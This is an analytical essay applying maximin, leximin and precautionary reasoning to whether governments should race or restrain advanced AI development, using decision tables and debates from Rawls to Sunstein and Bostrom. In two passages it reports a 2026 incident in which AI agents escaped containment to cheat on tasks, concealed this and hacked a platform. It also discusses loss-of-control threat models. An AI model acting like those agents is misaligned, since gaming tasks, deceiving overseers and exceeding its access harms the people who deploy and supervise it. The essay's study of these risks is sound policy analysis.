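# Maximin and the precautionary principle in AI competition policy

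## Choosing between racing and restraint without agreed probabilities

Maximin is a rule for choosing among policies when nobody can say how likely their outcomes are. It picks the policy whose worst possible outcome is least bad. The precautionary principle is a family of principles, some far more demanding than others, under which possible serious harm can justify, or require, protective action before there is proof. Writers have applied both ideas to nuclear power, genetically modified food and climate change. Both now appear in arguments about how fast to develop advanced AI, where the feared outcomes are extreme and people disagree widely about the odds.

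In simplified form, a government can choose between two AI policies. It can race, developing advanced AI as fast as possible to stay ahead of a rival, or it can choose restraint, slowing, capping or pausing that development, alone or by agreement. The rival is making the same choice at the same time. Brookings, a Washington research institute, posed the problem in the title of a 2026 discussion, *Can we slow down AI without losing to China?*

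### The two catastrophes

The main fear about racing is loss of control, in which AI systems act against human interests and nobody can stop them, no matter who built them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes systems that operate outside anyone's control, where regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts it as loss of control when people passively cede control or AI systems actively undermine it, and adds that people might deliberately release highly autonomous systems.

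A limited loss of control happened in the summer of 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a contained environment to cheat on their tasks, concealed what they were doing, and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Connor Martin's article for the Council on Foreign Relations, *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, lists the incident among the reasons for that autumn's alarm. The incident is evidence that containment can fail, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a failure could become permanent, which is what would make loss of control a catastrophe. Speed matters because safeguards take time to build. According to Martin, the hope is that a slower pace would allow people to get the safeguards right before the technology outruns those in charge of it.

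The main fear about restraint is rival domination, in which an adversary gains lasting and decisive power through AI. Strategists speak of a "decisive strategic advantage", which *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes as a military advantage large enough to effectively take over the world. That paper argues against pursuing one but grants that some important decision-makers take the idea seriously. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in September 2026 that "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this". Elgan (2026) quotes the remark and disagrees with it in *Let's compete with China on AI social impact*. Bessent conveys how bad he thinks defeat would be, but he doesn't estimate how likely it is or how likely a Chinese lead would be to last.

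*US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times, collects the views of Chinese experts who see the American camps for slowing down and for pressing on as two ways of containing China and preserving US technological hegemony.

Other disasters are possible too. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race might provoke a war, perhaps a nuclear one. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) adds that even a well-controlled system could concentrate enough power to destroy the democratic institutions it was supposed to protect. The example below leaves out both risks to keep the arithmetic simple.

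The choice between racing and restraint was still open in late 2026. In September the heads of several leading AI companies called for a slowdown, though Martin observed that none wanted to go first without some assurance about the others. Qi reports that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, replied that the country would lose its edge over China under a moratorium. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the two governments agreed that month to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". On 16 November the US tightened China's access to advanced AI chips. Three days later Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and, by Trump's account, favoured "minimum guardrails" for AI without defining "minimum", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).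 AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent said after returning that the leaders wanted humans involved in military decisions and that American labs had to keep their lead.

### Risk and deep uncertainty

If everyone agreed on how likely each catastrophe was under each policy, a government could weigh the catastrophes much as an insurer weighs fires. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) explained why some decisions do not allow this. He used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. With risk, people know the distribution of outcomes in a group of similar cases, either by calculation, as with dice, or from past statistics. With uncertainty, no such group exists, usually because the situation is "in a high degree unique". An insurer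 has records of many thousands of houses, but there are no records of earlier contests between great powers over AI that far exceeds human abilities.

John Maynard Keynes published a treatise on probability in the same year and reached a similar view. He treated a probability as the degree of belief that the evidence makes rational, and he held that many such degrees have no numerical value and some cannot even be ranked. If the barometer is high but the clouds are black, Keynes thought, it may be wrong to call rain more likely than not, less likely than not, or exactly as likely as not. Zappia (2023), in *Keynes's Treatise on Probability at 100 Years*, argues that this view lets people reason with intervals where they have no single figure. Keynes later gave examples nearer to policy, writing "We simply do not know" about matters such as the prospect of a European war and the price of copper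 twenty years ahead.

Under deep uncertainty, which economists also call Knightian uncertainty, people can list the possible outcomes but cannot defend or agree on probabilities for them. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024) distinguishes it from ignorance, where people cannot even say what kinds of harm they face, and from what he calls bounded uncertainty, where analysts know only that a probability lies within a range, such as between 10% and 20%. The narrower the range, the closer the case comes to ordinary risk.

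A sceptic can answer that anyone can produce a probability if pressed, but that probability may still be a poor basis for action. Knight partly agreed with the sceptic. He wrote that a person facing a single isolated decision expresses his opinion as a probability and then treats it like any other, so the distinction between risk and uncertainty makes no difference to what he does. Sunstein illustrates the problem with acting on such numbers using an example from the social theorist Jon Elster: a political scientist could be brought to name a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but hardly anyone would act on it.

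AI policy is far less remote than Norway in the year 3000, and experts do offer estimates, but those estimates are far apart. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that opinion on the likelihood of loss of control "varies greatly", and attributes this to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and how people will deploy them. The rival's conduct is also in dispute. American officials speak of a race with China as a fact, whereas *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that only Washington seems to be promoting the story of a race to superintelligence. A government that adopts one expert's figures therefore takes a side in an open dispute. This disagreement is enough to raise the question of how to choose without an agreed probability, even though it does not show that no probability exists.

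### Decision tables, expected value and maximin

Decision theorists lay out such a choice in a decision table. Each row is a possible state of the world that the chooser does not control, and each column is a policy the chooser could adopt. Each cell holds a score for how good the result would be.

When probabilities are available, the standard rule is to maximise expected value. The chooser multiplies each score in a column by the probability of its state, adds up the products, and picks the policy with the highest total. Keynes described this, with some irony, as a calculation of advantages and disadvantages, "each multiplied by its appropriate probability, waiting to be summed".

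Maximin does not require probabilities. The chooser finds the lowest score in each column and picks the policy whose lowest score is highest. The name is short for "maximise the minimum". The statistician Abraham Wald developed a rule of this form for statistical decisions in the 1940s. His version, usually called minimax, uses losses instead of gains, so it picks the option whose largest loss is smallest.

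An example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, quoted by Sunstein, shows how maximin and expected value can lead to different choices. With option A, you either receive $100 or get shot. With option B, you either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. Maximin picks B whatever the odds, because a slap is a better worst result than being shot. Expected value might favor A. Sunstein notes that A might seem the better choice if it were 99.99999% certain to bring the $100 and B were 99.99999% certain to bring the slap.

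Maximin requires only that the scores rank outcomes from worse to better. Expected value also requires the distances between scores to be meaningful, because it weighs a large loss in one state against smaller gains in others.

### A four-state example

The following invented example has four states because two things are unknown: whether people can control advanced AI developed at racing speed, and whether the rival races or holds back.

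| State | Race | Restraint |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1. AI is controllable and the rival holds back | 100 | 80 |
| 2. AI is controllable and the rival races | 90 | 0 |
| 3. AI is uncontrollable at speed and the rival holds back | 0 | 80 |
| 4. AI is uncontrollable at speed and the rival races | 0 | 0 |

In state 1, nothing goes badly wrong under either policy. A government that races scores 100 because it gets the benefits of AI early and a secure lead. One that holds back scores 80 because it gets most of those benefits later.

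State 2 is the scenario that advocates of racing have in mind. AI stays under control, and if both countries race, neither dominates the other. Racing scores 90 rather than 100 because the contest costs money and leaves the two sides more hostile. If this government holds back while the rival races, the rival gains decisive power, so Restraint scores 0.

Advocates of restraint have State 3 in mind. The rival is holding back, so the only dangerous programme is the government's own. Racing produces systems that nobody can stop and scores 0. Holding back avoids this, brings the slower benefits, and again scores 80.

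In state 4 both policies score 0. The rival is developing AI too fast for anyone to control, and the result harms every country whether or not this one also races. Restraint fails here because nobody can control the AI, whereas in state 2 it fails because the rival dominates.

The table gives the two catastrophes the same score, an assumption many people would reject. Some think human extinction is far worse than life under a foreign power, though others might consider permanent tyranny just as bad. The table also treats the rival's conduct as fixed, although a real rival may respond to what this government does.

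Some choices under deep uncertainty are easy because one option is better in every state. Sunstein gives the example of a regulation that costs $100 million and has benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion, which is worth adopting even at the low end of that range. The choice in the table is harder because Race does better in states 1 and 2, while Restraint does better in state 3.

If the experts agreed on the probabilities, expected value would determine which policy to choose. If p1, p2 and p3 are the probabilities of the first three states, Race has an expected value of 100 × p1 + 90 × p2, and Restraint has 80 × p1 + 80 × p3. State 4 drops out because both policies score 0 there. Race therefore has the higher expected value whenever 20 × p1 + 90 × p2 is greater than 80 × p3. The choice depends on how likely state 3 is compared with states 1 and 2, which the experts cannot agree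 on.

An old proposal, the principle of insufficient reason, treats every state as equally likely when there is no reason to favour any. At a probability of one quarter each, Race scores 47.5 and Restraint 40. Sunstein objects that the assumption is arbitrary, and the example supports his objection. If an analyst divides "uncontrollable" into two cases, one in which people cede control passively and one in which AI systems actively undermine it, the score in each case stays the same, but there are now six states. At one sixth each, Race falls to about 31.7 while Restraint stays at 40. The principle now favours Restraint only because the analyst described the same possibilities in more detail.

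Maximin doesn't have that problem, because splitting a state in two doesn't change the lowest score in either column. The lowest score is 0 for both Race (in states 3 and 4) and Restraint (in states 2 and 4).

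## The conditions under which maximin is a reasonable rule

Maximin ignores most of the information in a decision table. In the four-state example, it would give the same result if Race scored 100,000 in state 1 instead of 100, or if one of the bad states were almost impossible. Anyone who recommends the rule has to explain why a government should disregard that information.

*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* separates two possible explanations. One is ambiguity-aversion, the view that people who cannot assign sharp probabilities should decide as if the probabilities were unfavourable. The other is risk-avoidance, which gives extra weight to worse outcomes. A homeowner who pays more for fire insurance than the expected loss avoids risk in this sense, even though the insurer knows the odds well. Only ambiguity-aversion depends on deep uncertainty, so risk-avoidance could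 still justify caution if experts agreed on the probabilities. Either attitude leads to maximin only in an extreme form, because maximin gives all the weight to the worst case.

### Rawls's three conditions

The best-known defence of the rule comes from the philosopher John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He imagined people choosing the basic principles of their society without knowing what place they would have in it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, Rawls described maximin as choosing as if an enemy were going to assign you your place. He thought the rule suited this unusual choice and said it was not a suitable guide to uncertainty in general. Three conditions make it reasonable:

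- People have no reliable basis for estimating the probabilities.
- The maximin option guarantees a minimum they can live with, and they care little about what they might gain above it.
- The other options have possible outcomes that they could hardly accept.

Rawls thought the case for maximin was clearest when all three conditions hold to the highest degree. He later wrote that the lack of probabilities plays only a minor role and that the argument rests mainly on the acceptable minimum and the unacceptable alternatives. If so, better forecasts of AI catastrophe would not be enough to defeat a worst-case argument.

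One of Rawls's examples shows why the minimum matters so much. One lottery pays either nothing or *n* dollars, and another pays either 1/*n* dollars or one dollar. If *n* is 100, maximin picks the second lottery, which is absurd because it gives up a chance of $100 to guarantee one cent. But the choice is sensible if, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supposes, you need that cent to save your life, even though you know no more about the odds.

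Rawls also stressed that the people in his thought experiment choose only once and can never renegotiate, whereas someone who makes many small bets can recover from a bad one. This part of his argument applies fairly well to AI, since loss of control and rival domination are both supposed to be lasting. It applies less well to the policies themselves, since a government that holds back can change its mind while it still has time to catch up.

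The maximin rule for choice under uncertainty is easy to confuse with a criterion of fairness, also associated with Rawls, that gives priority to the worst-off people. Rawls (1974) distinguished the two in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*. Someone could accept the fairness criterion while rejecting maximin as a way to choose an AI policy.

### Gardiner's core precautionary principle

In 2006 Stephen Gardiner applied Rawls's conditions to environmental policy. He argued that when they hold, a society should take precautions against the worst case, and he called this the Rawlsian Core Precautionary Principle. In an example that meets all three conditions, you choose between one option that brings either $100 or getting shot and another that brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. You don't know the odds, you care little about the extra $50, and a slap is tolerable but getting shot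 is not. If the first option offered a cure for your fatal illness instead of $100, the gain would matter a great deal, and the cautious option would no longer be obviously right.

Gardiner thought climate change was a good real case for maximin because the climate system is too complex for reliable probabilities about the size and timing of the damage, the damage might be catastrophic, and the world economy could manage the cost of stabilising emissions. Sunstein disputes the claim about cost, arguing that a country that followed maximin on climate would have to spend so much, so quickly, that higher energy prices would probably cause significant poverty and unemployment.

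Gardiner added the requirement that the threats be realistic, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* lists as a fourth condition. Without this condition, anyone could defeat any policy by imagining a worse disaster.

"Realistic" is hard to define without bringing probabilities back in. Sunstein points out that dismissing a threat as unrealistic already means judging how likely it is. He takes Gardiner to mean that people can sometimes know one likelihood is trivial even when they cannot put numbers on the others. David Resnik, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his view, instead asks for scientific arguments that a threat is plausible, such as precedents, analogies or a good fit with other knowledge. He accepts that a plausible threat may still be extremely unlikely. The escape of OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026 is a relevant precedent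 under his test.

*There is no core to precaution* argues that no single decision rule captures precaution, and that a handful of practices from navigation match people's intuitions better than Gardiner's principle does. Gardiner's conditions could still describe when maximin is reasonable, even if precaution often takes other forms.

### Harsanyi's objection

In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* (1975), the economist John Harsanyi argues that maximin is irrational. He imagines a New Yorker choosing between a dull, badly paid job in New York and an excellent job in Chicago, which requires a flight that might crash. Maximin requires taking the New York job, however unlikely a crash is and however much better the Chicago job is. By the same reasoning, nobody could ever cross a street or drive over a bridge.

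Harsanyi argues that maximin violates a continuity requirement. As the probability of a disaster shrinks towards zero, its influence on the decision should shrink too, but under maximin it never does.

Rawls would not recommend maximin in this example either. His conditions are not met, because there are good statistics on plane crashes and the traveller cares very much about the better job. Harsanyi also granted that maximin sometimes gives reasonable advice, but claimed that it does so only when expected value would recommend much the same thing. On this view, restricting maximin to the right conditions makes it harmless but also unnecessary. However, checking whether the two rules agree requires probabilities, so his argument depends on whether a chooser can always supply them.

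Harsanyi believed that a rational chooser always assigns probabilities to outcomes, at least implicitly. Suppose someone offers you a choice of two free bets, one that pays $100 if a candidate wins an election and one that pays $100 if the candidate loses. Refusing both would be foolish, and choosing the bet on a win implies that you think the probability of a win is at least one half. Harsanyi also relied on a mathematical result showing that anyone whose choices satisfy certain consistency requirements, such as preferring A to C if they prefer A to B and B to C, acts as if maximising expected value with some set of probabilities. Someone who follows maximin therefore acts as if the worst outcome were almost certain, and is responsible for that estimate even if they never state it.

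Sunstein replies that choices show how someone acts, which may have little to do with the actual odds. An observer could work out probabilities from how his two Labradors react to cars and strangers, but the dogs may still be facing real uncertainty. He also imagines an urn with 250 blue and green balls in an unknown mixture, where drawing blue wins $1,000 and drawing green loses $1,000. An observer can't learn the mixture from a person's willingness to draw. Harsanyi's election bet is similarly limited, since it shows only whether the bettor's probability is above or below one half.

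This reply does not show that maximin handles missing evidence any better, and Harsanyi's consistency requirements still have some force. Sunstein considers the formal work inconclusive and thinks it has not ruled maximin out.

### Infinite risk aversion and triviality

Other economists objected that maximin makes sense only for people with infinite risk aversion, who would refuse any gain, however large, if it slightly worsened their worst outcome. Richard Musgrave wrote in 1974 that people may well accept a lower guaranteed floor in return for larger possible gains. Sunstein illustrates the objection with a choice between two options:

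| Option | Better outcome | Worse outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A | Great wealth and welfare (99.9999%) | Terrible (0.0001%) |
| B | Very bad (60%) | Just short of terrible (40%) |

Maximin picks B, which hardly anyone would want.

Sunstein nevertheless thinks the objection fails under deep uncertainty. The example is persuasive because it gives percentages, which analysts don't have in that situation. He concedes that the objection can still hold when analysts know a range of probabilities. If they know that the chance of a terrible outcome is between 0.02% and 0.05%, an unqualified maximin rule would still require eliminating that risk, almost regardless of what must be given up to do so.

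Rawls denied that his argument relied on a cautious temperament. He compared the choice to buying insurance, which people do without being unusually timid. He thought that even a person who loves gambling has reason to protect the freedoms that let them gamble later.

The opposite objection is that Rawls's conditions make maximin trivial, because people should obviously avoid a possible catastrophe if they give up almost nothing by doing so. Sunstein gives the example of paying $1 to remove a catastrophic risk of unknown probability, and observes that real policy disputes are rarely so easy. Dropping the requirement that the forgone gains be small would make the rule apply to more disputes, but Harsanyi's traveller would again have to turn down an excellent job.

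One way to keep the rule from being trivial is to reinterpret what it means to care little about gains. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jonathan Aldred takes it to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no potential gain can outweigh them, which lets the rule apply even when the gains are large. But this reading requires a strong claim about values, since nearly everyone treats some gains, such as a better job, as worth a tiny risk of death.

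### Sunstein's conclusions

Sunstein's *The Paralyzing Principle*, published by the Cato Institute, argues that the precautionary principle forbids every course of action, including inaction. His *Maximin* (2020) calls maximin a "terrible idea" for regulation in general because it is likely to reduce well-being. He makes exceptions for worst cases that are very bad and fairly probable, and for improbable ones so bad that avoiding them is worthwhile even in expected value. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis can justify precaution in both cases. He also makes exceptions for "fat tails", where very bad outcomes are more probable than merely bad ones, and for deep uncertainty, where the argument for maximin has to rely less on cost-benefit analysis.

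In his 2024 article, Sunstein suggests asking how much worse the worst case is than other bad outcomes, and how much people would lose by avoiding it. He compares one option whose best and worst outcomes are 10 and −5 with another whose outcomes are 15 and −6. Maximin picks the first because its worst outcome is better. That is a poor reason to give up the larger gain if the difference between −5 and −6 hardly matters and 15 is much better than 10, but maximin is much more attractive if the difference between −5 and −6 is a matter of life and death. This comparison requires no probabilities, but it requires scores that show how far apart the outcomes are.

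He also warns that a society facing many possible catastrophes of unknown probability could spend everything on preventing a few of them, leaving nothing for very bad hazards with a 90% chance of happening. New technologies might also bring what he calls miracles, extremely good outcomes that are as hard to predict as the worst ones.

Sunstein says that eliminating the worst cases from AI would also sacrifice extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. He still concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable against catastrophes of unknown probability when waiting to learn more would be imprudent, and he includes AI among his examples. These views are compatible because strong measures need not remove every possible danger. But he is discussing a regulator deciding what to do about a technology, with no rival state to consider. His argument for maximin is strongest when one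 policy has a far worse worst case than the other, and advocates of racing and restraint disagree about how the worst cases compare.

### Whether forecasts of AI catastrophe are usable

Shulman and Thornley collect several forecasts of AI catastrophe in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*. The philosopher Toby Ord put the existential risk from advanced AI at 10% over the next century. Joseph Carlsmith put it above 10% before 2070. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, the median respondent gave a 5% probability that AI would cause human extinction or permanent and severe disempowerment. These figures date from 2020 to 2022, before most of the recent progress in AI. Shulman and Thornley also mention a criticism that answers to a previous survey changed implausibly with small changes in wording.

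Such numbers are too unreliable to treat like insurance statistics, but they may justify a rough range, and even that can matter. In the four-state table, Race has the higher expected value whatever the rival does, provided the chance that AI is uncontrollable at racing speed is below 20%. That threshold depends heavily on the scores, and would fall to 2% if both catastrophes scored −900 instead of 0. With those scores and a 5% or 10% chance of uncontrollable AI, the better option would depend on what the rival was likely to do, and the forecasts above give no probabilities for that. Rawls's condition about missing probabilities is therefore only partly met, because there are rough ranges for one catastrophe but much less evidence about the other.

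Shulman and Thornley think governments can use rough estimates and ordinary cost-benefit analysis to justify spending much more on preventing catastrophes, without relying on maximin. They consider nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI together, and define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They estimate that a package of precautions would cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade and reduce the risk of such a catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.

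With a world population below 9 billion, a global catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people. Cutting its probability by 0.1 percentage points would cut each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points, saving an expected 181,500 lives in a population of 330 million. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, that is worth about $1.27 trillion. Discounting by 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, well above the cost. The package would still break even if it reduced the risk by only about 0.06 points.

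The estimated reduction in risk is the weak point, because Shulman and Thornley defend it as a low bar without arguing for it fully. They think 0.5 points is a better estimate. Even if they are right, their result does not show how fast to develop AI, because the AI part of the package, at most $10 billion, pays for safety and governance research that a government could fund while racing or while holding back. The method would also be hard to apply to rival domination, because it measures benefits by the value of lives saved, and a country could lose its freedom permanently without many people dying.

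### Whether the gains are small and the minimum is acceptable

The benefits a government gives up by holding back AI depend on how long it does so. A short pause mainly delays them, but a permanent cap could forfeit much of the money, health and safety that Sunstein has in mind. Even a delay harms people who die of a disease that faster progress would have cured. An advocate of restraint can answer, as Aldred would, that no such gain outweighs human extinction, but that answer works only if restraint does secure an acceptable outcome.

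The case for maximin also depends on which threats count as realistic. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that alarm among leading AI experts is already great enough to meet the threshold of "serious or irreversible damage" in international law. It compares the situation to the 1990s, when small island states called for precaution on climate change before the scientific consensus was as strong as it is now. Widespread expert concern is a good reason not to dismiss loss of control, though it gives little indication of how probable that outcome is. Some senior officials believe that domination by a rival is a realistic threat, and a government would need a reason to dismiss that too.

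In the four-state table, these judgements can decide the result. If a government is sure that the rival will hold back, perhaps because of an agreement it can verify, only states 1 and 3 remain. Restraint guarantees 80, while Race offers 20 points more at the risk of scoring 0. This is close to the situation Rawls described, and maximin favours restraint. If the government is instead sure that it can control AI at any speed, only states 1 and 2 remain. Race scores higher in both, so the government needs no special rule to choose it.

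If both threats are realistic, all four states remain, and both Restraint and Race can end at 0. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the minimum that maximin guarantees must be acceptable, but neither policy in the table guarantees an acceptable minimum.

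## What maximin recommends when every policy can end in catastrophe

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that maximin has strange implications if the worst outcome is possible whatever people do. Human extinction is such an outcome. For example, a collapse of the vacuum of space, triggered in a remote galaxy a billion years ago, could reach Earth at any moment, and no policy can prevent that. Every policy therefore has extinction as its worst case. Bostrom concluded that maximin implies that people should do whatever would benefit them most if they were about to die, and so should all start "partying as if there were no tomorrow".

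This conclusion depends on whether the scores count how people spend their last days before extinction. If extinction scores 0 regardless, every policy ties, and maximin doesn't favor the party. If the last days count for something, the party has a slightly better worst case, so maximin recommends it even over a policy that would make extinction much less likely.

The same thing can happen in the four-state example. Suppose racing brings a few years of faster growth, worth one point, before people lose control of AI. Race then scores 1 in states 3 and 4, while Restraint still scores 0 in states 2 and 4. Maximin now picks Race only because people would have lived a little better before the catastrophe.

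A defender of maximin can reply that vacuum collapse is too far-fetched to count, since Gardiner required threats to be realistic. That answers Bostrom's example, but state 4, in which a rival builds AI that nobody can control, is much harder to dismiss. Bostrom raised a similar possibility about nanotechnology, asking whether a ban in most countries would make anyone safer if a few less scrupulous countries went ahead. He also thought it would be misguided to put the total risk of existential disaster, meaning extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, below 25%.

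The objection is more damaging when applied to safety measures. Suppose a government could race with a safety programme that keeps its own systems under control but does not affect the rival's. The score for racing in state 3 rises from 0 to, say, 90, while the score in state 4 stays at 0. The programme prevents a catastrophe in one state and does no harm in the others, yet maximin ranks racing with it no higher than racing without it.

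Bostrom's alternative, a rule of thumb he calls maxipok, is to maximise the probability of an "okay outcome", meaning one that avoids existential disaster. In the four-state example, Race avoids catastrophe in states 1 and 2, and Restraint in states 1 and 3. Maxipok therefore favours Race if state 2 is more likely than state 3, and Restraint if state 3 is more likely. It also favours the safety programme as long as state 3 has some chance of happening. A government using maxipok doesn't need exact probabilities, but it must judge whether state 2 or state 3 is more likely, and the experts disagree about that too. Maxipok also treats all existential disasters as equally bad.

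### Ties, paralysis and arbitrary choices

Critics who say that maximin fails when every policy can end in catastrophe may have different failures in mind. One is a tie between Race and Restraint, which have the same lowest score, so maximin gives no reason to prefer either. A government can still choose on other grounds, such as cost or a second decision rule, but these critics object that maximin gave no help with the kind of decision it was meant for.

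Paralysis is a different failure, in which a rule forbids every option. The rule "never adopt a policy that could end in catastrophe" does this in the example, since both policies could. Maximin always permits at least one policy because it only ranks them, and in any finite list at least one policy has a worst score at least as high as every other policy's worst score. Rawls's requirement of an acceptable minimum does not change this. If no policy met it, he would conclude that maximin is the wrong rule for the situation, not that every policy is forbidden.

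A rule can also pick one policy because of a detail that should not matter, such as how an analyst divided up the possibilities. This can be worse in practice than a tie, which plainly settles nothing, because people can mistake the arbitrary choice for a reasoned recommendation. Attempts to break the tie between Race and Restraint easily produce this kind of arbitrary choice.

### Leximin and the number of states

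The most natural way to break the tie is leximin, an extension of maximin. If two policies have the same lowest score, leximin compares their second-lowest scores, then their third-lowest, and so on until two scores differ. In the four-state example, both policies have 0 as their two lowest scores. The third-lowest is 90 for Race and 80 for Restraint, so leximin picks Race.

A ten-point difference between two good outcomes has now decided between two policies that can each end in catastrophe. It is hard to say how much such ordinary differences should count. In *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, Stefánsson (2018) proves impossibility results for two plausible versions of the principle. These results illustrate how hard it is to make precaution consistent with accepting any trade-offs between catastrophic risks and more ordinary goods.

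Leximin's choice of Race also depends on how the analyst divides up the states. State 3 covers every way in which the government's own racing programme could get out of control while the rival holds back. An analyst could split it into two states, one in which AI systems escape from a laboratory and one in which they escape after a company has released them. Each policy scores the same in both new states as it did in State 3. Race now has three scores of 0 while Restraint still has two, so leximin chooses Restraint.

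| Description of the states | Race, worst to best | Restraint, worst to best | Leximin picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original four states | 0, 0, 90, 100 | 0, 0, 80, 80 | Race |
| State 3 divided in two | 0, 0, 0, 90, 100 | 0, 0, 80, 80, 80 | Restraint |
| States 2 and 3 both divided in two | 0, 0, 0, 90, 90, 100 | 0, 0, 0, 80, 80, 80 | Race |

An advocate of racing can reverse the result by dividing state 2 as well, perhaps into domination by military force and domination by economic pressure. As long as both catastrophes score 0, leximin in effect counts the states in which each policy fails, so either side can win by listing more ways for the other side's policy to go wrong.

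In *Decision-Making under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice*, the economist Eric Maskin (1979) worked out which conditions lead to which decision rule. One condition, which maximin meets, is that dividing a state into several states with the same outcomes should never change the choice. Maskin thinks this condition captures complete ignorance better than any other, since people who know nothing about likelihoods have no reason to care how many states a possibility is divided into.

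Leximin also meets a condition that Maskin introduced to the subject: adding states in which every policy has the same outcome should not affect the choice. This answers the version of Bostrom's objection in which extinction scores 0 whatever people do beforehand. If the vacuum collapses, every policy scores 0, and leximin compares them on the states where they differ. Under maximin, adding one state of unavoidable extinction makes all the policies tie.

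It would be convenient to have a rule that met both conditions and was sensible in other ways, but Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, proves that any plausible rule depends on how people divide the states. His proof uses three options:

| State | A | B | C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2a | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2b | 1 | 2 | 1 |

When only A and B are available and 2a and 2b are treated as a single state 2, A scores 2 in state 1 and 1 in state 2, and B scores the reverse. Nobody has reason to think either state more likely, so A and B should rank equally. If dividing a state makes no difference, they remain equal when state 2 is split into 2a and 2b. They also remain equal when C is added, provided that an extra option does not change how the others compare. C has the same scores as B, but with those for states 1 and 2b swapped,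 so B and C are equal too. A and C are therefore equal. But C is never worse than A, and it is better in state 2a.

At least one idea in this chain must be rejected. Maximin drops the last one, that an option that is never worse and sometimes better should rank higher. It ranks A and C equally because both have a lowest score of 1, just as it ranks racing with and without the safety programme equally. Leximin ranks C above A, but its rankings depend on how people divide the states.

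The theorem weakens one argument for maximin. Unlike the principle of insufficient reason, maximin gives the same result when an analyst divides a state, but only because it ignores every improvement that leaves the worst case unchanged. The theorem also gives reason to be cautious about claims that precaution is irrational. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart 2025) discusses the philosopher Martin Peterson's argument that the precautionary principle, once made precise, conflicts with other supposed norms of rational choice. Every rule for choosing without probabilities conflicts with at least one plausible condition, so a government must decide which condition it can best do without.

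### Whether rival domination is worse than loss of control

The tie in the four-state example exists only because both catastrophes score 0. A difference of a single point can break it:

| Score for rival domination | Maximin with all four states | Maximin without state 4 |
|---:|---|---|
| −1 | Race | Race |
| 0 | Tie | Tie |
| 1 | Tie | Restraint |

If domination scores −1, the lowest score for Restraint is −1 and the lowest for Race is 0, so maximin picks Race. If domination scores 1, the policies tie, because both have a lowest score of 0 in state 4. Maximin then picks Restraint only if the government leaves out state 4, which raises Restraint's lowest score to 1.

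In this example, maximin therefore gives a recommendation to people who think domination is the worst outcome, but those who think loss of control is the worst outcome must also show that restraint would prevent it. This difference comes from the table's assumption that a country that races cannot be dominated. If it could race and lose, both policies would have a worst score of −1 and would tie again under maximin.

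Leximin does better here. When domination scores 1, it picks Restraint even with state 4 included, because the second-lowest score is 1 for Restraint and 0 for Race. Dividing the states no longer changes the result either. But leximin's choice now depends entirely on which catastrophe the government considers worse, however small the difference.

During the Cold War, people debated a similar comparison under the slogan "better red than dead". McMahan (1986), in *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations*, argued that nuclear war would be a greater evil than Soviet domination. Most people living under Soviet domination seemed to find their lives worth living, and he expected most people in the West would too. A nuclear war would also kill people in countries that had no part in the conflict. He thought the freedoms the West hoped to protect would not survive the war anyway, because any government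 that emerged from the ruins would be authoritarian.

McMahan's main argument is that it matters much more that future generations exist than that they avoid living under Soviet domination. He accepted that a nuclear war would probably not cause extinction, so this argument applies more directly to a loss of control over AI that killed everyone. His comparison with life in the Soviet bloc applies less well, because Soviet rule in Eastern Europe collapsed within a few years of his essay, whereas the fear about AI is that it could make domination permanent.

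80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* argues that a perpetual dystopia could be as bad as extinction, or possibly worse. It draws on the philosopher Toby Ord, who considers an oppressive regime a dark age if it eventually ends and leaves humanity's chances of a good future intact, but an existential catastrophe if it destroys almost all of those chances, even if the regime does not last for millions of years.

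It is uncertain whether a regime could last long enough to matter in this way. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted less than thirteen years. The economist Bryan Caplan, quoted in *What the Future Holds*, thinks earlier totalitarian regimes ended through military defeat or because a dictator's successors relaxed the system, partly after seeing how much better people lived elsewhere. A world government would have no foreign enemies and no freer countries for comparison, and new technology could improve surveillance and extend dictators' lives. Caplan puts the chance of perpetual totalitarianism at 5% over the next thousand years. 80,000 Hours considers it much less likely. Even if AI gave a rival decisive power, turning that power into permanent worldwide tyranny would take further steps.

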